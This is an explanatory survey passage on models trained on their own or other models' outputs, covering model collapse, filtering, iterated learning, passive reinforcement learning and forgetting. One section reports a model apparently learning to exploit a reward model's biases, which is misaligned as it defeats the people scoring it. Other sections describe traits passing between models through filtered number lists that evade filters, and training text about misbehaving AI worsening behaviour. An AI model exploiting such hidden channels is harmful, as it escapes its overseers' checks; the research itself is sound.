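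"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" (Shumailov et al., 2024) describes an experiment with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles. The model then read each block of 64 word fragments and wrote the next 64, and these continuations became the next generation's training set. The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles reduced perplexity from 115 to 34, and training on generated text raised it again. The ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

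Later generations produced more of the text that was likely under the original model, along with some errors that the original would never have produced. Discouraging repeated phrases made the models worse, doubling their perplexity. Some of the narrowing probably came from generating text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations. Gerstgrasser and colleagues later found that models deteriorate faster when sampling favours likely words.

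In the same paper, performance fell only slightly when each generation also trained on a random 10 per cent of the original data. Schaeffer and colleagues add that in the 2023 version of the experiment, perplexity rose at first, then levelled off, even without any original data.

### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacing the data in each generation with adding to them. For linear regression, they could calculate the error exactly. If c is the first model's error, the error after n generations is

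c × n, if each generation's data replace the last

c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), if the data accumulate

The i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the accumulated data, so its noise moves the fit only 1/i as far as it would in a fit to that batch alone. It therefore adds 1/i² as much squared error. The sum of 1/i² over all batches never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

Accumulated datasets are also larger, which might explain the benefit. To check, the researchers considered a third arrangement, in which each new dataset is entirely synthetic but as large as the accumulated one would be. The terms in the sum are then no longer squared, and the error grows slowly but without limit.

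| Generation | Replace | Replace with ever larger datasets | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

*Error as a multiple of the first model's error.*

Experiments with small language models, of 9 to 125 million parameters, showed the same difference. Test error rose for every model when new outputs replaced the earlier data, and stayed the same or fell when they were added to it. The original data was TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The experiments therefore support keeping the first dataset even when models wrote it, but they don't show that human text gives special protection.

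When models train on accumulated data, rare features can disappear even while average error stays low. In a test with pictures of faces, such models still produced the main kinds of variation but no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses.

### How much fresh data is enough?

New human text also keeps arriving, and nobody can reliably separate it from machine-written text. Turgeman and Tirer study this case for the Gaussian in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026). Each new batch mixes real samples with generated ones, and the fit does not distinguish between them.

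One of their results makes a striking contrast with the 37 per cent above. If the original 100 real numbers simply stay in the pool, the expected variance never falls below 98 per cent of the true value, however many generated numbers join them. That prevents a collapse, but the estimate may settle some way from the truth. It converges on the truth only if the following sum over all generations is infinite:

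Σ (real share of the new batch) × (new batch's share of the pool)

If batches are of equal size, the new batch in generation t makes up about 1/t of the pool. If 1 per cent of each batch is real, the sum behaves like 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit, so the estimate converges. If the real share of each batch shrinks as 1/√t, the sum is finite and the estimate does not converge.

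Convergence can be slow despite this guarantee. The mean converges at the best possible rate if less than half of each batch is generated. Above half, convergence slows, and it becomes arbitrarily slow as the share of real data approaches zero. Convergence that takes many generations would be of little use to a company that trains one new model a year.

*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This seems to contradict Turgeman and Tirer's result mostly because the synthetic data come from different sources. Dohmatob and colleagues keep a flawed source fixed, so its errors limit the model however much data is added. In Turgeman and Tirer's loop, the source is the current model, which improves as real data come in.

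Researchers also define "collapse" differently. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight definitions, including any increase in error, error that grows for ever, vanishing variance and the loss of rare data. They argue that the most alarming results depend on deleting all earlier data after each generation, which does not happen on the internet. They expect models to lose some rare kinds of data, though they cannot say how much or how fast, but they do not expect a catastrophic rise in average error.

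The kind of synthetic text matters too. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 language models on different mixtures. With large datasets, models trained on one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Training only on rephrased pages was no faster than training on ordinary ones, and training only on newly written "textbooks" was notably worse. Rephrased pages may have done less harm because their content still comes from the original writers. Kang and colleagues tested a single round of training, not what happens when the models' own text feeds further rounds.

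### Whoever filters also selects

Developers rarely train on a model's outputs without first discarding the ones that look bad, and even a weak preference in this filtering can have a large effect over repeated rounds. Suppose that half of a model's answers are formal and half informal, and a filter accepts 90 per cent of the formal ones and 80 per cent of the informal ones. If each new model reproduces the mixture it was trained on, every round multiplies the odds of a formal answer by 9/8. The share of formal answers rises to 76 per cent after 10 rounds and 91 per cent after 20.

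Filtering is selection, unlike the drift in the Gaussian, because answers vary, the filter keeps some kinds more often than others, and the next model is trained on the answers that remain.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses filtering by an imperfect verifier. In the paper's linear model, the verifier has its own estimate of the true parameters and accepts any data point close enough to what that estimate predicts. Filtering can improve the next model because it removes noise. Over many rounds, however, the model converges on the verifier's estimate, including its errors. Making the verifier stricter changes the speed of convergence but not the final result.

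They also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it on its own output 40 times. The digits degenerated unless a verifier filtered the output. With the filter, they became sharp and looked comparable to those of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images, because the verifier supplied extra information.

A filter that keeps the highest-scoring outputs has a different drawback. Yi and colleagues describe earlier work by Damien Ferbach and colleagues, in which repeated curation pushes a model towards the highest-reward outputs and eventually eliminates the diversity of what it produces.

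To explain a trait in a series of models trained on filtered outputs, we need to know who or what did the filtering. If people or an unrelated model did it, much of the direction of change came from outside the series. If an earlier version of the same model did it, that version's preferences shaped its successor's behavior, so the network supplied part of the selection as well as the variation.

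### What a chain of learners converges to

Learners can also push the data in a direction of their own, even when nothing filters it. In iterated learning, each learner picks up a language or skill from the previous learner's output and then produces the examples for the next one. Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish analyzed this process for Bayesian learners in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (2007).

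A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, p(h), which is the probability it gives to each hypothesis h before seeing any data. After seeing data d, it updates to the posterior:

p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) p(h)

Each learner then draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior and uses it to produce new data. Suppose the learners in one generation hold hypotheses in the proportions given by the prior. Their data then occur in the proportions that the prior predicts, so averaging the next learners' posteriors over those data gives back the prior, and the next generation holds hypotheses in the same proportions. If every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other, the chain converges to these proportions from any starting point.

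For example, there are two languages, A and B, and every learner has a prior of 80 per cent for A. Each hears one word, which indicates the speaker's language correctly 90 per cent of the time. Start with a speaker of B:

| Generation of learners | Chance of speaking A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 57% |
| 3 | 68% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 80% |

The original speaker's language no longer affects the result, and the learners' bias determines it. If the learners heard more words, the language would change more slowly, but the result would be the same.

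The theorem requires that all learners share the same prior, learn only from the previous learner, are right about how speakers produce data, and draw from the posterior instead of picking the most probable language. The last condition makes a large difference. If learners always pick the most probable language, the one-word example ends with half of them speaking A, because a single word is enough to override the prior. If the word is right only 70 per cent of the time, it never overrides the prior, and everyone speaks A from the first generation on.

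Neural networks don't meet these conditions exactly. A network's closest equivalent to a prior is whatever its architecture, starting parameters and training method make easy to learn. The theorem suggests that in a long chain with no fresh data, these biases gradually replace the original text as the main influence on what the models produce. This is the kind of direction that Laland and his co-authors attribute to development, since it comes from the learner and not from earlier selection. A steady supply of outside data limits the effect.

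Experiments with people show that both learners and filters shape what is passed on. Laland and colleagues cite laboratory work in which artificial languages became structured because people retained the combinations of symbol and meaning that were easiest to learn. In one such study, *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory* (2008), Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith taught people made-up words for pictures of moving coloured shapes and used each person's answers to teach the next. The languages became easier to learn, but mostly by losing words, so that one word came to cover many pictures. In a second experiment, the researchers removed duplicate words from the answers before passing them on, and the words developed parts that stood for colour, shape and movement. The learners didn't know about the filter and weren't trying to invent a grammar.

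Linguists who follow Mayr object that passing on a language is only a proximate mechanism. The objection is weak for a series of language models, because training on earlier models' text is part of the history that explains why a later model has a trait.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

A trait can also pass between models through text that seems unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. In one experiment with GPT-4.1 nano, the share of the student's answers naming the owl as its favourite animal rose from 12 to about 60 per cent.

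The effect mostly failed when the teacher and student came from different starting models. Some mathematics shows why a shared start could matter. Suppose the student has parameters θ and the teacher has θ + Δ. Let J list how much each output changes with each parameter, for whatever input the student is training on. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, and a small update to close that gap moves the student's parameters in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own change is

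Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

Imitating the teacher on any subject moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them. There is no reason to expect this if the two networks began with unrelated parameters. The argument covers small changes to the parameters, and extending it to a teacher that has only been given a prompt requires assuming that the prompt acts much like such a change.

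Later work found the effect to be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied models whose parameters are public, mainly a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less computation because it freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. The untrained student named the wolf in 8.9 per cent of its answers. After training on numbers generated by a teacher that favoured wolves, it named the wolf in 1 per cent at rank 2, 50.4 per cent at rank 32 and 10.3 per cent at rank 512. When Nief and colleagues trained all the parameters, the effect disappeared.

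The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. A student trained under the prompt "You are Qwen" named the wolf much less often when tested with no system prompt or with one that identified it as ChatGPT. The rate of wolf answers rose to 97.9 per cent when both training and testing used the ChatGPT prompt. The effect did not appear for dolphins or in a Llama model.

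Calling this an artefact of LoRA is fair for the models they tested. That explanation may not cover Cloud and colleagues' strongest results, which came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how the service works. Even a fragile effect is a problem for anyone who relies on filters, since this one occurred after a filter had removed everything but digits. Two models that share starting parameters may also pass on traits through text that would have no such effect on an unrelated model.

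### Machine-written text and text about machines

The strength of these loops depends partly on how much public text models write. Schaeffer and colleagues cite an estimate by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that its models were producing about a thousandth of humanity's daily words in early 2024. Much of that presumably stayed in private conversations. The share is far higher on the open web. The marketing company Graphite (2025), in *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, ran a detector on 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. The detector classed about half of new articles as mainly machine-written by late 2024, and the share stayed roughly level until the sample ended in May 2025.

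An estimate that half of new articles are AI-generated doesn't mean that half of the training data is. Detectors make mistakes, new articles are only part of the training data, and developers also keep older text and filter what they collect. The AI-generated share is still far too large to treat as zero.

Models may also change what people write about AI, and that text can shape later models. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues tested the effect of such text by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of writing about how AI systems behave. Extra documents about badly behaved AI made the models behave worse, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their score for misaligned behaviour from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened both effects but did not remove them. The researchers chose the documents, so the experiment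 does not show whether earlier models change what people write about AI.

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reports a case in which both steps happened. Early versions of the model sometimes mentioned Jones Foods, a company that researchers had invented for an experiment on an earlier model, Claude 3 Opus. Public transcripts of that experiment had entered the new model's training data. Claude 3 Opus had written much of the text, but the company and the scenario came from the researchers. The case is therefore better evidence that text can link two generations than that the first model gave the second a trait of its own.

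## Experiments that isolate the network's contribution

An unrolled diagram shows where a network could influence its own training, but not whether the influence makes any difference. To find out, a researcher can cut one path, keep everything else as similar as possible, and compare the results. There are four main ways to do this.

| Design | What the researcher does | What stays the same | What differs |
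|---|---|---|---|
| Yoked | Gives one learner's data to another | The data and their order | Whether the learner determines the data |
| Frozen generator | Takes all the data from a saved copy of the network | The starting network, the prompts and the reward function | Whether later updates affect the data |
| Substituted outputs | Takes the data from another model | The learner, the prompts and the training method | Which model produced the data |
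| Sham | Lets the learner act and pay the cost, but blocks the effect | The available actions and their costs | Whether the actions change the surroundings |

### Two kittens on a carousel

In the best-known yoked experiment, from 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein reared kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten in each pair walked, and a mechanism carried the other through equivalent movements, so both saw much the same things. After eight weeks, they tested the kittens on a visual cliff, where a sheet of glass covers a shallow surface on one side and a deep drop on the other. The active kittens could tell the two sides apart, but the passive ones gave no sign of doing so. Held and Hein concluded that animals have to move themselves to learn to guide their movements by sight.

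In 1970, Hein and colleagues tested whether being carried had made the passive kittens reluctant to respond to anything they saw. Each kitten used one eye while it walked and the other while the apparatus carried it. The kittens later passed the cliff test with the eye they had used while walking and failed it with the other. A general reluctance would have made them fail with both.

Other researchers found the carousel result hard to replicate. In 1988 Walk and colleagues suggested that passive kittens learn less because they pay less attention. They gave some kittens toy cars to watch, and let others drive a small cart by lifting their heads to close a switch. Both groups learned to perceive depth without walking, while kittens with similar exposure to light but nothing to hold their attention did not. But the kittens that watched cars also moved their heads a lot, so they weren't entirely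 passive.

Studies of people had similar problems. Held and his colleagues found that people wearing prisms learned to correct for the distortion if they walked around, but not if someone pushed them in a wheelchair. People who drove the wheelchair themselves also failed to adapt, so control over what they saw wasn't enough. Other laboratories found that people could adapt without moving themselves. By the late 1970s, most researchers thought that active movement helped but wasn't essential.

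The carousel equalised what the kittens could see, but not what they attended to or how they moved their heads. Yoking is easier with networks, because a program can copy a batch of data exactly.

### Two networks and one player

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a version of the carousel for networks that learn to play Atari video games. These networks estimate the value of each possible move, the future reward it should lead to. They usually play the move with the highest estimate, and occasionally play a random one to explore.

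Two networks with the same architecture started from different random parameters. Only one, the active network, played during training, and both learned from the same batches of its recorded moves, in the same order. The passive network played only in tests, which did not feed into its training. A full run had 200 rounds of a million steps each.

The passive network usually did much worse. Scott Fujimoto and colleagues had reported this effect in 2019, and Ostrovski and colleagues reproduced it in 57 Atari games, in several simpler environments and with a second type of learning system. After 100 million steps on Atari, the two networks preferred different moves in, on average, more than 75 per cent of the situations in the data, although they had trained on identical records.

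In this basic version, the passive network still had some influence over its training signal. The target for a move is the reward from that move plus the estimated value of the best next move, and each network used its own estimates. The researchers then gave the passive network the active one's targets as well, so both trained on the same data and targets, but the gap narrowed only slightly. The passive network still learned effectively only in the easiest games, such as Pong.

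The different starting parameters might have been responsible, so another version removed that difference too. The researchers trained a network normally, made an exact copy, and froze the original. The frozen network kept playing, and the copy trained on the data this produced. The copy started out playing very well, and its data came from the same policy it started with. Its scores still collapsed in all but the easiest games.

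They also trained a copy on a fixed store of the original's last million moves before the freeze. Many slightly different versions of the network had made these moves. The copy's scores still fell, but more slowly.

The copying experiments combine a yoked design with a frozen generator. The network and its data matched perfectly at first, but later changes in the network could not change the data. A further experiment restored part of that influence by letting both networks play and training the second on a mixture of their records. The gap between the networks shrank substantially when 10 to 20 per cent of the mixture came from the second network's own play, and it disappeared at 50 per cent.

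### Errors that only the player discovers

Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the failure to moves that the active network rarely makes. Suppose a game has four moves and the active network picks one at random 1 per cent of the time. Each of the three moves it doesn't favour makes up 0.25 per cent of its records from a given situation. If the passive network wrongly rates one of these moves highest, it will choose that move 99.25 per cent of the time when it plays by the same rule, but the move will still make up only 0.25 per cent of its training data from that situation. An active network with the same wrong estimate would get 397 times as many chances to correct the error.

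This also suggests why a little self-generated data helps so much. If both networks reach the situation equally often and 10 per cent of the data come from the second network, the overestimated move makes up about 10 per cent of the records from that situation, 40 times its previous share.

A lookup table stores a separate value for every move in every situation, so even rare records would eventually correct the error. In a network, each update for a common move can also shift the estimates for rare ones, and errors can therefore persist no matter how long training lasts.

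Several further tests support this explanation:

| Change | Effect on the passive network |
|---|---|
| The active network makes more random moves | It does better relative to the active network |
| The game sometimes ignores a move and repeats the last one | Little change |
| It makes more updates on the same data | It does worse |
| It learns to match the active network's estimates for every move, including moves not made | The gap shrinks greatly and closes in some games |
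| It trains only its last layer and shares the other four with the active network | It does as well as the active network |

The third row rules out too little training as the cause. The researchers also had a copy learn to predict the rewards that followed the frozen player's moves. Its predictions for those moves became accurate, but its play still collapsed because it was also choosing among moves that the frozen player rarely made.

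Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that deep reinforcement learning for control is unstable on almost any fixed distribution of data. Their evidence comes from networks that estimate the value of moves and then pick the move with the highest estimate, so one inflated estimate can determine what the network does. A language model that learns to imitate correct answers doesn't select words this way, so the conjecture may not apply to it.

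### Fresh answers and old ones

Experiments on language models have mostly concerned forgetting, in which training on one task damages a model's other abilities. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to follow instructions, answer general-knowledge questions or solve arithmetic puzzles. They measured how far accuracy fell on other tasks.

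Some models learned to imitate correct answers from a much larger Llama model (substituted outputs). Others imitated correct answers they had written themselves before training began (a frozen generator). A third group trained with GRPO, which uses new answers from the current model at every step. The table gives the average fall in accuracy on other tasks, in percentage points, for the two smallest models. A negative number means accuracy rose.

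| Model and training task | Larger model's answers | Own answers from before training | Fresh answers (GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, knowledge | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, knowledge | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, arithmetic | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

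In three of the six cases, a model forgot more after training on its own old answers than after training on the larger model's answers. Training on data the model wrote itself therefore does not guarantee less forgetting.

Besides using fresh answers, GRPO differs from imitation in other ways, such as learning from wrong answers and comparing each score with the group's average. Chen and colleagues separated these factors in several ways. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler method without the group comparison, generally forgot far less than models that imitated the larger model, though they often learned less than with GRPO. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved by 7.5 points on the arithmetic puzzles with REINFORCE and by 60.4 with GRPO. Removing GRPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model also made little difference, except when Llama models trained on instructions.

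The most informative comparison kept the imitation method but changed when the model wrote its answers. Two Qwen models wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the prompts instead of reusing the old ones. They learned about as much as, or more than, models that imitated the larger model, and they forgot little or nothing. They also made more passes, so the amount of training was not equal, but extra training would normally be expected to increase forgetting. This is good evidence that a network's updates, by changing its later training data, can help determine which abilities it keeps.

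Chen and colleagues also ran something close to a yoked control. They saved the answers from a GRPO run and trained another model to imitate them. Unlike the passive Atari networks, this model did nearly as well as the GRPO model, learning slightly less and forgetting slightly more.

### Closeness to the starting model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than imitating other models' answers. On science questions, they compared two methods that used fresh answers with two that used fixed ones. One method in each pair also learned from wrong answers. Both methods that used fresh answers preserved other abilities better, whether or not they learned from wrong answers.

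Their explanation is that a network trained on its own answers finds a solution close to what it already does. They measure closeness with KL divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities:

D(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log(q(y)/p(y))

One of their experiments used images of handwritten digits and counted any even label as correct for an even digit. Suppose a network shown an even digit gives the label 4 a probability of 0.4, the label 0 a probability of 0.1, and odd labels the remaining 0.5. If it samples labels and keeps only the correct ones, 80 per cent of those kept will be 4 and 20 per cent will be 0. The divergence of this mixture from the starting network is 0.69, the lowest possible for labels that are always correct. A teacher who labels every even digit 0 is equally correct, but a network that matched that teacher would have a divergence of 2.30.

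The divergence between the starting and trained networks, measured in the opposite direction from the one used in this example, accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment and 71 per cent in the language models.

Shenfeld and colleagues then calculated the correct labels that were closest to the starting network's preferences. A network trained to imitate these labels forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning, although it had no influence over the labels once training began. They found that a network trained on the answers of an RL-trained network learned and forgot roughly as much as one trained by reinforcement learning directly. So the benefit comes from the distribution of the data, and reinforcement learning is one way to obtain a suitable one.

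KL divergence may not fully explain forgetting. Chen and colleagues found only a moderate correlation of 0.52 between the two in their models. For example, when the smaller Llama model trained on general knowledge, it forgot more but diverged less by imitating its own old answers than by imitating the larger model's. Their simulations suggest that reinforcement learning starts to cause forgetting when the new task is very far from what the model already does.

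These results are consistent with the Atari experiments because the learners faced different problems. The passive Atari network had to judge moves it rarely saw, whereas a model that imitates saved answers only has to make those answers more likely. The Atari network that learned to match estimates for every move did much better, which fits this explanation.

### When another model writes the answers

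In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) tested replacing a model's own outputs with another model's in several European languages. EuroLLM, a model with 9 billion parameters, wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and a separate reward model scored them. The researchers trained EuroLLM to prefer the best answer over one that scored about two standard deviations below the average. They then repeated the process with answers from aya, a model with 3 billion parameters.

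The table shows how far EuroLLM's average test score changed, in points, when it trained on seven languages together.

| Language | EuroLLM's answers | aya's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.1 | +1.7 |
| German | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| English | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Spanish | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| French | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Italian | −1.3 | −0.1 |
| Dutch | 0.0 | −0.7 |

EuroLLM did better with its own answers than with aya's in five of the seven languages, but the average gains were only 0.4 and 0.2 points, respectively. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the source of the data matters and their quality does not. The comparison is too weak to show this, because aya is a smaller model and its answers may have been worse. They also sampled aya's answers with much less randomness (a temperature of 0.1, against 0.7 for EuroLLM). This probably made aya's answers more alike, and the method depends on differences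 between answers. Training aya on EuroLLM's answers would help separate these possibilities.

Zhang and colleagues call EuroLLM's own answers on-policy, but the model generated them all before training started. Updates to the model could not affect them, so even the better-performing version had no feedback loop during the run. The experiment compares two fixed datasets, one of which suits the model better.

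They also tried adding the loop by having EuroLLM write new answers during training. On Danish tasks, training on the fixed set raised its score by about 0.6 points, while training with new answers left it within 0.2 points of its starting score and gave more variable results. They suggest that the model was learning to exploit the reward model's biases. The test covered one language and used 16 new answers per prompt instead of 64, and they describe it as only suggestive. Still, it contrasts with Chen and colleagues' result, where fresh answers helped and a rule checked whether each answer was correct. Closing the loop may do harm if the scorer has faults that a network can exploit.

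### Keeping the cost and blocking the effect

A sham control is useful when an action uses up resources as well as having an effect. The simulated agents in *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* lost 0.05 units of energy each time they released a chemical. A comparison with agents that couldn't release anything might have shown a difference due to the energy loss alone, so the sham agents had to lose that energy too.

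The study predicted that the chemical would help behaviour become more varied than in earlier runs, where variety had levelled off. The chemical did not have this effect, and it made no difference to complexity either.

This is evidence against only one predicted effect of niche construction, because the chemical could have changed which agents survived without making behaviour more complex. It is also unclear how the chemical could have affected the agents, since the only senses the study describes are for two background chemicals and the agents' own energy. In a later version with genomes that could grow more freely, genome complexity and the number of species did differ between the real and sham conditions. That comparison is preliminary because it used only four random starting points and 5,000 generations.

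Researchers could use sham controls with networks too. In *Absolute Zero*, the same model writes problems and solves them, so it may become a better solver partly because writing problems is good practice. A sham version would still train the model to write problems, but would have it solve problems of similar difficulty from a saved list. If the model's solving improved just as much, the gains would not depend on its control over which problems it solves.

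### Matched data and changed rewards

In the Atari and forgetting experiments, the networks affected which moves and answers they learned from, but the evidence doesn't show that they changed what was rewarded. The rules of the Atari games were fixed, and so were the rules used to judge answers in Chen and colleagues' work. The networks' influence was therefore mostly relocation. A network can end up with data that suits it, much as a lizard finds a suitable temperature by moving into shade, without changing what counts as a good answer.

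To test for perturbation, a researcher must hold some behaviour fixed while the conditions change. One way is to save a set of moves or answers early in training and score the same set again later. Suppose that in self-play, attack A beats the early opponent in 60 per cent of games and attack B in 45 per cent. Against the later opponent, A wins 35 per cent and B wins 50 per cent. B is now the better attack although neither attack has changed, so the network's learning has altered its selective environment. Answers to arithmetic problems scored by a fixed rule would keep the same ranking.

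Researchers need a second experiment to show that this change affected the network's later traits. In the hide-and-seek game, they could take hiders from just before they learned to lock ramps and train two copies, one against seekers that keep learning and the other against saved seekers that had never used a ramp. If only the first copy learned to lock ramps, the seekers' learning would help explain the behavior. If both did, something else must have led the hiders to lock ramps.

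### A checklist

Before running a comparison:

1. Identify every path from the network to its training signal. In the basic Atari experiment, the passive network had no control over the data but still set its own targets.
2. Start both learners from the same parameters where possible, and repeat the run with different random numbers.
3. Match the number of examples, the number of updates and the randomness of sampling.
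4. If another model supplies the data, choose one of similar ability, or test the quality of its answers separately.
5. Check that the intervention worked, and that the effect it blocked could have reached the learner.
6. Measure the trait that needs explaining. Average accuracy can stay the same while other abilities disappear.
7. To show that the network changed what was rewarded, score the same behaviour under the old and new conditions.

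The results are also easy to misread:

| Result | Misreading | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A passive learner fails | The active learner changed what was rewarded | The passive learner may lack data about its own mistakes |
| A passive learner succeeds | No network shaped the training | Another network may have shaped the data |
| A network learns better from its own outputs | Feedback caused the improvement | The outputs may come from a frozen copy and simply suit the learner |
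| A frozen generator does as well as a live one | Ordinary training has no loop | The loop may exist but have little effect, or its benefits and harms may cancel out |
| A sham control makes no difference | Niche construction doesn't matter | The effect may not have reached selection, or the researcher may have measured the wrong trait |

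## Explaining a trait when the network helped to shape its training

Suppose a language model has a habit of testing the programs it writes. Before submitting a program, it writes a few tests, runs them and fixes any failures. Its designers rewarded correct programs and never mentioned tests. There are several good explanations of why the model runs them, which differ in what they compare the model with. The example is invented and its numbers are simple, but its update rule is the policy gradient that real training methods estimate.

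### A model that tests its programs

The proximate explanation describes the mechanism that triggers the tests. When the model has finished a draft and the text so far contains no test result, a group of internal units activates and makes the command for running tests much more likely. A researcher could check this by switching the units off in a copy of the model. If the copy stopped testing but otherwise worked as before, the units would explain why the original runs tests and the copy doesn't.

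The one-way historical explanation is that tested programs scored higher. Training gave a reward of 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one. Half of the model's drafts were correct, and testing led it to repair two-fifths of the wrong ones. Tested programs earned 0.7 on average and untested ones 0.5, so the updates made testing more likely. This explains why the model runs tests, while a model that started with the same parameters but was trained with a reward function that penalised testing does not.

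That explanation assumes there were tested programs to reward. At the start, the model ran tests on 20 per cent of tasks, a habit it had learned from text by human programmers. Because it already ran some tests, the updates could reinforce testing and make it more common, so later batches contained more tested programs. This reciprocal explanation accounts for why the model runs tests when another model, with the same problems, reward function and number of updates but almost no early testing, does not.

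A short calculation shows what each explanation leaves out. Let p be the current probability of testing, and D the average reward of tested programs minus that of untested ones. One update of size 1 changes the logarithm of the odds of testing by

2p(1 − p)D

The table gives the probability of testing after 500 updates. One reward function scores only correctness, so D is 0.2. The other also deducts 0.3 for running tests, so D is −0.1.

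| Starting network | Correctness only | Correctness, minus 0.3 for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on 20% of tasks | 99.5% | 1.0% |
| Tests on 0.1% of tasks | 0.12% | 0.09% |

Tested programs score higher in both networks under the correctness rule, so the one-way explanation predicts the same result in both. But the frequent tester passes 50 per cent on the 17th update, and the rare tester needs about 2,500 updates. Luck would also matter in real training, which works from samples. A group of 16 attempts by the rare tester would include a tested program only 1.6 per cent of the time. The right-hand column shows that the early habit of testing isn't enough by itself, because it fades if testing loses more reward than it gains.

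As in other runs with fixed problems and a fixed rule, the loop involves biased variation and relocation but does not change what counts as a good answer.

### One event in two explanations

When the model ran a test at the tenth update, the units active at the time explain why it did so. That test also led to a reward that strengthened the habit of testing, so it is part of the history of the model at update 500. One view is that an event can play both roles while why the model ran the test and how it acquired the habit remain distinct questions. Laland and colleagues take this view of peahens' preferences, which influence their current choice of mate and are also a source of selection on peacocks' tails.

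Ramsey and Aaby (2022), in *The proximate-ultimate distinction and the active role of the organism in evolution*, interpret Mayr's proximate and ultimate causes as triggering and structuring causes. A triggering cause sets off an event, and a structuring cause explains why the trigger has that effect. When a room cools and the heating comes on, the fall in temperature is the triggering cause, and the electrician's wiring of the thermostat is the structuring cause. In our model, a finished draft triggers a test, and earlier updates explain why finished drafts have that effect. The test at update 10 was triggered in this way, and it later helped to structure the model's response to other drafts.

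The best argument for keeping the questions separate is that their answers can vary independently. A model could develop the same units despite having a different history, such as learning by imitating other people's tested programs. Two models with the same history of rewards could also develop different mechanisms, one that responds to finished drafts and another that runs tests at regular intervals.

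Rama, who thinks every cause of evolution acts on individuals, objects to calling an organism's actions both proximate and ultimate causes. By the same reasoning, scoring a program is as local as writing it. Hazelwood's argument about parts and wholes also applies here. The tested programs in a batch are part of the selection at that update, so they can't also cause it.

These are good reasons to stop sorting events into two kinds, but they don't affect the two questions. Vromen (2017), in *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity*, proposes keeping "proximate" and "ultimate" for explanations and using other words for causes. He also notes that "reciprocal causation" suggests causes that interact simultaneously, whereas the human cooperation researchers he discusses assume that the causes interact in sequence. Unrolling a training run shows the order in which the causes act.

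### Joining both explanations in one causal model

A more radical view is that the distinction fails because neither explanation is complete alone. The mechanism doesn't explain how the model came to have it, and nobody could work out the history without knowing how often the mechanism produced tests and how well the model repaired its drafts.

The philosopher Jun Otsuka put this argument in mathematical form in 2015, and Otsuka (2018), in *Ontology, Causality, and Methodology of Evolutionary Research Programs*, summarises the result. Each of his causal models has three parts:

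1. A graph, whose arrows show what affects what.
2. Equations that specify each of those effects.
3. A probability distribution for the variables that nothing else in the graph affects.

Together these are enough to calculate the terms of the Price equation, and so the change in a trait from one generation to the next. If genes affect a trait, the trait affects fitness and every effect is linear, the result is the breeder's equation, in which the change equals the selection differential multiplied by the trait's heritability. Other mechanisms need other graphs. For niche construction, Otsuka adds a variable for the niche, which individuals alter and the next generation inherits, and this changes the prediction. He concludes that proximate causes are ultimate causes, because the equations for evolution follow from the arrows between proximate causes.

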